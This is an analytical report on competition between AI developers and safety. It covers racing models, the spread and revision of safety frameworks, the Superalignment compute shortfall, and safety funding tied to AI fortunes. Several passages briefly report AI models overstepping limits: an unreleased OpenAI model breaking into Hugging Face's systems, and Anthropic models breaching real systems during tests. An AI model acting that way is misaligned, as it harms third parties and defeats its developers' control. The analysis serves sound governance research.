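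Herding probably played a smaller part. A hyperscaler can see its own orders and how much of its capacity customers are using, so it has much better private information than the followers in a simple cascade. Microsoft also spent far less than Amazon in the third quarter, and its shareholders did not punish it for doing so. The case for herding is stronger among investors, some of whom bought because they feared missing out.

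This evidence does not settle whether the spending is efficient. The estimate of 1.5 times the efficient level comes from a model, not a count of unused data centres, and in late 2026 customers still wanted more computing power than they could get. But part of that demand came from developers that depended on investors' money, and companies had already committed to much of the spending for 2027 and beyond.

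A slowdown in AI revenue would be a clearer test. If hyperscalers have relied on their own evidence, those with the weakest orders should cut spending first, and the others should cut by different amounts. If they have been protecting their reputations, they are more likely to all keep spending until one cuts, and then the rest will soon follow. If they are in a contest for customers, a company with strong finances might even spend more, hoping to win customers from rivals that can no longer afford to build.

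## Safety commitments and spending inside AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Hyperscalers race by spending money, but AI developers can also race by taking less care, for example by skipping tests or releasing a model before its safeguards are ready. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice to take less care.

### Trading safety for speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

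A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e = 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is large, a team that drops all its precautions will still rarely overtake a more capable one.

Armstrong and colleagues first suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

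s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if µ is at least en. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions, while five teams choose s = 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a level of precaution s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. If every team's capability is public, the leader wins with s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A narrow lead is therefore dangerous, because the leader takes few precautions. If it took more, the second team would gain by dropping enough of its own precautions to overtake it.

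The table applies the formulas to two sets of values and gives the chance of disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams (µ = 2, e = 1) | Five teams (µ = 2, e = 1) | Two teams (µ = 5, e = 0.5) | Five teams (µ = 5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Ignorance is always safest. More teams usually mean more risk, but in the middle row on the right, going from two teams to five lowers the risk. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

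Frontier developers are closest to the bottom row, at least for models they have released, and their leads are narrow.

### What the model leaves out

One objection to the model is that safety work does not always slow a team down. Customers will not pay for an AI system that deletes their files, so a developer that wants to win also has to make its systems reliable. This argument is good for common failures but weaker for rare catastrophes, which a company may not experience before it has won its customers.

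The real race also differs from the model in that no single winner takes everything. The lead among AI models has changed many times since 2024, and a company that loses one round can win the next, so it has less reason to gamble everything on speed. But in the model only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas several real developers could each have an accident. The total risk could therefore be larger even if each company gambles less.

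In the model, every team also knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. In practice, developers disagree about the danger. If the most optimistic developer takes the fewest precautions, it is more likely to finish first, and the risk will be higher than that developer believes.

Finally, the teams in the model cannot make agreements or persuade one another to be careful, and no regulator oversees them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements, shared discoveries and mergers could reduce the danger. Anthropic hoped to influence its rivals by example.

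### How safety frameworks spread

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which safeguards it will apply at each level of model capability. METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

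The dates below come mostly from the companies' own documents, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, lists Google's editions.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments |
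| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic's second version |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind's second version |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI's second version |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind's third version |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's third version, a complete rewrite |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind's version 3.1 |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic's version 3.4 |

OpenAI published its safety framework 90 days after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published its own almost eight months after Anthropic, but the order of publication alone does not show that either company copied Anthropic.

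At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Google DeepMind issued the second version of its framework in the week before the Paris summit, and OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) came out three days later. The shared deadline explains that timing better than imitation does. METR later counted twelve developers with frameworks.

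The footnotes contain better evidence of copying. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its use of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP", which had introduced such reports six months earlier. OpenAI also credited Meta with influencing its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about complying with new laws, that its approach draws on METR's original proposal.

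The companies imitated one another in adopting safety frameworks, but this was not an information cascade, because each could read the others' reasoning as well as see what they had done. Strategic complementarity also played a part. Google writes that some of its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, so one company's safeguards become more valuable when others adopt them too. Each new framework also made such frameworks easier to put into law. GovAI notes that they became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

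The companies copied the structure of the frameworks more closely than they copied the thresholds. All three have rules for AI that can automate AI research, but they define the danger differently.

| Developer | Threshold for automated AI research | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
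| Anthropic | AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Complete a list of security and monitoring projects and publish an externally reviewed risk report |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Assess the remaining risk before release or high-risk internal use; recommend very strong security for the whole industry |

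A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. This makes it hard for a developer to tell whether a rival has broken a rule the developer itself would have followed.

### Revisions in both directions

AI companies have loosened their safety frameworks in some revisions and tightened them in others, so competition does not appear to have steadily weakened every framework. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced its teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. In May 2025 it decided that its main security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. In April 2026 Google recommended stronger protection against insiders for models that cross its weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds.

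OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in 2025 and now deals with it through other policies. The current version of Google's framework includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, which Google calls exploratory. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent assessment, concluded that this version was an improvement overall but still relied on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

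### What happens if a rival is less careful

All three companies now take rivals' conduct into account, and two have written that a rival's weak safeguards could justify weaker safeguards of their own.

Under OpenAI's clause, the company could adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is that a rival's unsafe release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

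Google considers other public models as part of its ordinary procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also accept weaker security for a model if similar public models have weak security. It says its security recommendations will be effective only if the entire field applies them.

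Anthropic made the largest change to its safety commitments. Its earlier policy promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this had not yet happened. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change.

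Anthropic's safety policy does not oblige it to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released one at least as good, but an April 2026 amendment made clear that the company might stop anyway. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* overstates the policy by reporting that Anthropic would not stop. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must both approve the decision. Anthropic must also publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation.

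Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. It also promises a delay if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This second promise is close to the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. It may rarely apply, since the median leader has lately stayed in front for about seven weeks.

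### When the argument about rivals is sound

Imagine that four companies offer models that could help a terrorist build a weapon. The risk of an attack is 10% if all four have weak safeguards and 2% if all four have strong ones. A company that strengthens its safeguards alone achieves almost nothing, because terrorists will use the other three models. Each company can truthfully say that its own release adds little risk, even though weak safeguards at all four make an attack five times as likely.

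The argument is much weaker for accidents caused by a company's own model. If each of four developers has an independent 5% chance of losing control of a model, the fourth adds about 4.3 percentage points to the risk that at least one of them does, even though the other three are just as careless. Google's framework seems to reflect this difference, since it lists rivals' public models as a reason to accept a risk of misuse, but not as a reason to accept the risk that Google's own model will act against human control. It does let Google compare itself with rivals when deciding how well to protect such a model from theft.

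OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's should, in principle, prevent the two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. If the rival's safeguards scored 4 out of 10, OpenAI could lower its own from 8 to 5, but not to 3. The least careful developer would still determine how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards. Keeping the promise also depends on measuring a rival's safeguards, which are partly secret.

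Critics objected to the clauses for different reasons. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's willingness to adjust its requirements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, praised other parts of the new version but complained that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Zvi Mowshowitz's main complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which he argues made it harder for AI companies and governments to coordinate in future. He also credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance and with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write frameworks.

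The opposing argument is that a promise nobody would keep is worth little. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change at Anthropic, thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and that public goals work better. A little evidence supports this view. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. But companies choose their own goals, and this one did not require Anthropic to give up a product or a lead over competitors.

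On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Its framework requires it to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped part of the work, pausing one kind of training for two weeks and putting its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. It also began rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The framework, or the concern behind it, did interrupt development, but OpenAI decided how much to pause and what the next rules would be.

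### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get enough compute, and people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anything near the promised amount.

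The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not what the company would buy later. If OpenAI had 100 units that year and tripled its supply annually, the 20 units promised to safety work would be about 7% of its compute in 2024 and 2% in 2025.

OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team is the clearest known case of a frontier developer giving safety work less than it had promised. Competition may have been the cause, since OpenAI was short of compute because it was serving many customers and training new models, both of which helped it compete. But Sutskever and Leike, who led the team, had also fallen out with the company's leadership, which could also explain the shortfall. OpenAI has not published how much compute the team received or how much its other safety teams used.

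### Counting what companies publish

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Finke tried to estimate safety's share of research at three companies from what they had published. The sample was 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used an AI model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then fitted a trend for each company.

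Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. It fell at Anthropic, which many people regard as the most safety-conscious of the three. Finke calls this downward trend "very robust" but warns that it may only mean that the company's product teams had started publishing more.

OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, so a typical year has about six, and reclassifying one of them would change that year's share by 17 percentage points. The comparison between companies is also unfair, because a research index includes minor papers that would not appear on the front page of a company's website.

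Readers raised two larger problems in the comments on a repost of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched, so the count was probably too low for Anthropic. Readers also objected that companies keep most of their work on improving frontier models secret but publish a good deal of their safety work, a problem that would remain even if Finke included every public page. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of research in other sciences, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its output.

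Greater secrecy can make a company's research appear to shift toward safety when it has not. For example, a company might have 30 safety projects and 70 projects to improve its models. If it publishes 20 of the safety projects and 10 of the others, safety makes up 67% of its publications but only 30% of its research. If it then publishes only five of the others, safety's share of publications rises to 80%, although the research has not changed. This effect could explain part of OpenAI's apparent improvement.

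So the count cannot show the true share, or even whether that share is rising. It also gives every title equal weight, although one safety paper might need a few weeks of one person's time while another needs thousands of chips.

### Less safety work, or a smaller share of it?

Total safety work inside the leading companies has almost certainly grown since 2023. Before then none of them had a safety framework, and they now test models for several kinds of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company monitors all internal use of models with access to tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. Axios reports that OpenAI is also giving more compute to understanding how its models reason and act.

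Much of the recent growth followed an accident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic announced that its own models had breached real systems during tests. By November, despite competition, OpenAI was holding back a model that did not meet its standards and Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

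It is not known whether safety's share of research spending has grown. Total research spending has risen so fast that safety's share could have fallen even if safety spending rose substantially. For example, if a company triples its research budget and doubles its safety spending, safety's share falls by a third. The estimate of Anthropic's research computing from its share-sale filing cannot settle the question because it does not separate safety research from other research.

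Staff numbers are almost as scarce. In August 2026 Darth Sahara (*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*) reported that Google was moving 90 specialists who assess the risks of its Gemini models from DeepMind to a division that handles public policy. That figure is a minimum for the number of staff doing one kind of safety work at one company, and it does not show whether the team had grown. The move could make the specialists either more independent of the people building the models or less able to influence them.

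Growth in safety work would not rule out harm from competition, because companies might have spent even more on safety if they had faced no rivals. Competition can reduce safety spending by drawing staff and compute into new products. It can also increase that spending, because it produces more capable models that need more safeguards, and business customers may insist on those safeguards.

The available evidence that competition has weakened companies' safety promises is clearer than the evidence that it has weakened their practices. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its unconditional commitment, and OpenAI's and Google's documents make some safeguards depend on what rivals do. Safety work probably grew in absolute terms, while its share of compute probably fell at some companies, especially OpenAI after 2023. The claim about compute share is a judgement based on one broken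 promise and how fast total compute has grown, and good internal figures could easily overturn it.

### The figures that would settle it

Each company would need to publish its total research compute for every year since 2022 and the share that went to safety, split into at least three parts: research on making models safe, tests before release, and the running cost of safeguards such as filters. Without that split, a company with many customers could report a large increase in safety spending just because it was filtering more messages.

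An outside auditor would need to apply the same definitions of safety work to every company, because much of this work, such as training models to follow instructions, makes models both safer and easier to sell. Companies could report such work separately, so that readers could calculate safety's share of spending with and without it.

Compute figures alone would miss safety work that depends mostly on people, so companies would also have to report how many full-time safety staff they have and how many leave each year. A record of the compute that safety teams requested and received would show whether they were short of it. For each major model, companies could also report how many days they spent on safety tests and whether they cut any planned tests.

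To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need these figures by month, not just by year. They could then check whether, in the weeks after a rival's launch, testing time and safety teams' compute fell below what the company had planned before the launch. If this happened after many launches, at several companies, it would be strong evidence that competition cuts safety work. If companies kept to their plans after rivals' launches but safety's share still fell, the more likely cause would be that they had planned from the start to expand everything else faster.

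## Outside funding for safety work and its tie to AI fortunes, 2022 to 2026

Much of the safety work outside AI companies depends on donations. After one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two non-profit research groups, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. The $36m grant came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

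### Who pays

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund is itself a small funder. Many of its figures are best guesses, so the last column gives the basis for the 2026 figures.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own plan, for all catastrophic risks |
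| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate; no list of grants yet |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The most it plans to give to all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | 100 | A target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for its first round of grants |
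| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Mostly projections from part of the year |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Its $1 billion also covers other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, so the table overstates its spending on AI. Its commitments specifically to technical AI safety, security and building up the field also grew rapidly. They were $168 million in 2024, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and $351 million in 2025.

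The 2026 total still includes planned funding. By the autumn, Coefficient's public database listed only about $287 million in grants for the year from the two funds that Manifund counts, although it left out at least one grant of $160 million.

The table also counts some money twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants and is one of the four smaller funders. Manifund thinks such overlaps make little difference overall.

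But separate rows can share a donor. Most of Coefficient's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2026 Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons. A project that applies to all three funders may therefore be asking the same two people for money.

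### The loss of FTX

Safety groups lost a major funder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had supported effective altruism, and FTX's charitable arm made grants through its Future Fund. The collapse hurt organisations that had counted on promised grants, and some recipients had to return money already received, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

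A funder that enters a field and then withdraws can leave it with a worse problem than it had before. Suppose 100 researchers share $20 million a year. A new donor doubles the budget, and another 100 people leave other careers to join the field. If the donor then withdraws, the original $20 million is enough to pay only half of the 200 researchers.

Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, told Transformer that charities would not have to repay gifts from Anthropic's staff if the AI industry collapsed, because the donors had earned their shares legitimately. A fall in AI shares would differ from the FTX collapse in this respect, though charities would still lose future gifts.

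### The new fortunes

Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated in May that about $370 billion of charitable wealth depended on OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion when the company was worth $850 billion. Anthropic's seven founders owned about 13% of their company, then worth $900 billion, and had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, or roughly $90 billion. Ransohoff added $60 billion for Anthropic's other employees. If these donors gave away 10% of the total each year, they would spend $37 billion.

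Just 5% of that would match everything in Manifund's table for 2026. Most of the money will probably go to other causes, since the OpenAI Foundation also funds medical research and many Anthropic donors are interested in global health.

The 10% is a guess. Ransohoff notes that foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year on average, while donor-advised funds pay out 20% to 25%. Donor-advised funds are accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for choosing a charity. The political theorist Rob Reich was more doubtful. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion with Berger, he said that wealthy people had tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year, even during earlier waves of philanthropy. At those rates, $370 billion would produce between $3.7 billion and $5.6 billion a year.

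The value of the shares has changed even faster than the estimates of how much donors will give. In January 2026, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* put the foundation's assets at $130 billion. Ransohoff's figure four months later was $90 billion higher. Anthropic was worth about $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading in November, twice the value Ransohoff used.

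### If the share prices halved

If both companies lost half the value they had in May, the $370 billion would become $185 billion, and a 10% payout would fall from $37 billion to $18.5 billion. Donors could soften the drop by giving 10% of their average wealth over the past three years. They would then give about $31 billion in the first year after the fall, $25 billion in the second, and $18.5 billion in the third, so charities would have two years to find other money or shrink gradually.

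If share prices halved, some donors might cut their giving by more than half. For example, an employee with $10 million of shares might plan to keep $6 million for her family and give away the other $4 million. After the fall, she would have $5 million and give nothing. The founders pledged 80% of their wealth, so their giving would fall only in proportion to it.

TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for checking AI systems just as the case for checking them became stronger. Whether the budget would fall depends on how much of today's safety money comes from AI shares. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case of a funder that depends on them, but if it gave half of the expected $250 million, the 2026 total would fall by only 7%. The largest funder's money came mainly from Facebook, so TNW's claim is more accurate as a warning about the future than as a description of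 the present.

But Coefficient is not fully protected from an AI bust. Meta, Facebook's parent, is one of the largest spenders on AI data centres, so whatever part of Moskovitz's fortune is still in Meta shares would probably lose value too. He may also own a large stake in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, estimates that he held between 0.8% and 2.5% of the company in January 2026 and says he had moved $500 million of the stake into a non-profit vehicle, but these figures are unconfirmed.

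Coefficient's spending also depends on money it expects but does not yet have. In July 2026 it raised its allocation to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, from $175 million to $1 billion for the year. It did so mainly because it expected more future money from Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) and other donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Much of that money depended on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive. Coefficient didn't name the assets, but AI shares are the obvious candidate.

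That decision was about health, but Coefficient wrote that it was spending faster in all areas. If a bust returned Coefficient's safety grants to their 2025 level and halved the OpenAI Foundation's giving, the total in the table would fall 39%, from $1,852 million to $1,136 million. This would be a serious loss for groups that had just expanded, though the total would still be twice that of 2025.

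Existing grants would delay the damage from a fall in share prices. For instance, Coefficient has promised Redwood more than $70 million over two years, so a fall might not affect Redwood's budget right away. Groups whose grants were about to end would be most at risk.

### Would a bust make safety work more necessary?

A company short of cash may cut its own safety staff or release a model before finishing its tests, which makes outside checks more valuable. But it may also train fewer large models, leaving outsiders with less to check. Computing power would probably become cheaper, and laid-off engineers easier to hire, so each grant dollar could pay for more work.

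The link between AI shares and safety budgets can be useful. If AI advances faster than expected and the companies' shares rise, donors who own those shares have more to give as the dangers grow. A donor who sold everything early would have a steadier income but less money in the situation that worries her most.

This protection fails when share prices and capabilities move in opposite directions. If AI models keep improving but close competition drives down what companies can charge, customers would get most of the benefit, the shares would fall, and the danger would keep growing. TNW's argument is strongest for this kind of bust and weaker for one in which AI itself disappoints.

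### Donors who think alike

Funders can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each of four funders has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project. The chance that all four reject it is less than 1% if they judge independently, but 30% if they all follow the same adviser, and adding more funders who follow that adviser would not lower it.

Many of the people who give or direct this money know one another. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. The OpenAI Foundation hired staff from both Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, also advises Schmidt Sciences on its safety programme. Some of the reporting on these ties comes from Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

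Funders who have studied the same problem may support the same group because it does good work, so none of this proves herding. But some procedures could turn one early judgement into several grants, as in an information cascade. BlueDot offers to introduce the projects it funds to Coefficient and Longview. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had already won a small, fast grant. About 40 people can each approve these grants from their own budgets, which leaves more room for disagreement than a single committee would.

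Researchers could test whether later funders are herding by asking them to score a random selection of projects, first without knowing who had already given money and then again after being told. If the scores rose, the funders would be learning from earlier funders or following them. Comparing how the projects turned out could help show whether the funders gave too much weight to the earlier grants.

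### Who gets to criticise the companies

Donors who own shares in an AI company may prefer to fund safety work that does not slow the company down. Anthropic's current safety policy recommends that developers ask independent bodies to review their claims about safety. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of that policy, has pointed out that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might do these reviews. A reviewer funded this way might soften its criticism without anyone asking it to.

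Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A rejected applicant has reason to think so, and Coefficient may instead doubt that her campaign works. The evidence of bias would be stronger if funders with AI shares consistently gave less than other funders to groups that want binding limits, even when the groups had similar records.

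Some donors are already exceptions to the expected bias. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, reports donations from rank-and-file employees at every frontier AI company who want their own industry regulated.

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest, because its wealth depends almost entirely on one developer. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the foundation's programme on AI risks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that other non-profits and foundations were questioning the foundation's independence and accountability. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants in this programme. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients, so outsiders could not check whether it was funding OpenAI's critics.

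### What funders and charities are doing about it

Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, as well as from governments and political parties active in AI policy. It pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries and says none dominates. Its funding policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though its donors could still own AI shares through ordinary investments.

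Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies when it thinks their work will reduce risk. In October 2026 it announced that it would immediately donate any resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it does not profit if its policy grants help those companies. Any gains pay for mosquito nets. According to the charity, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The announcement covers only shares from Coefficient's own investments, not its donors' own holdings.

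Some recipients of safety funding limit what they accept from the AI industry. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives at frontier developers but accepts gifts from ordinary employees. Epoch AI takes money from large AI companies. Transformer found that, as of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from developers' employees.

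Strict rules against taking AI money may make a group rely even more on Coefficient. Coefficient has asked for more funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets", and a few have come forward. The German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years in September 2026. A coalition of foundations called Humanity AI has promised $500 million to give people more say over how technology develops. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that its members planned to pool their money in a fund run by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. The coalition's aims are much broader than preventing catastrophes, so only part of that money is likely to reach the groups that test frontier models.

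Refusing gifts from AI companies protects a group's independence but not its income if the market falls. Donors can help protect that income by selling some shares early and giving charities the cash in advance. A foundation that sells half its AI shares and holds the proceeds in cash loses 25% of its assets if the price then halves, instead of 50%. A charity with three years of funding in the bank can also publish an unwelcome finding without worrying about next year's grant.

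## Attempts to slow down together in late 2026

Outside groups can report that AI development is going badly, but only developers and governments can slow it down. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or delayed part of their work and called on the whole industry to be more careful. How far this restraint can spread depends on what a company would do if it knew its rivals had slowed down.

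### A dilemma or an assurance problem

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each choose whether to slow down or race. In the tables below, Alder's payoff comes first and Birch's second.

| Dilemma | Birch slows down | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alder races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. If Birch slows down, Alder gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing down. Birch faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down.

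| Assurance problem | Birch slows down | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Alder races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In an assurance problem, each company would slow down if it were sure that the other would too, perhaps because it fears an accident more than it wants to win. If Alder thinks Birch will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 4q to Alder and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so Alder slows down if q is more than one half. In the dilemma, racing is always worth 1 more than slowing down, even if Alder is certain that Birch will slow down.

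The more companies there are, the harder it is for each to be confident that the others will slow down. Suppose that a single company racing ahead would spoil a joint slowdown, and that each rival has an independent 80% chance of holding back. A company with one rival can be 80% confident that the slowdown will hold, but this falls to 51% with three rivals and 33% with five.

Proof that rivals have slowed down would solve an assurance problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody also has to punish racing, and with the payoffs in the table any penalty above 1 would be enough. Repeated dealings can also deter racing, because a company that breaks a truce gains 1 at first but loses 2 in every later round if its rival retaliates. The threat of retaliation is useless if the winner of one round can get so far ahead that there are no later rounds, which is a common fear about AI that improves itself.

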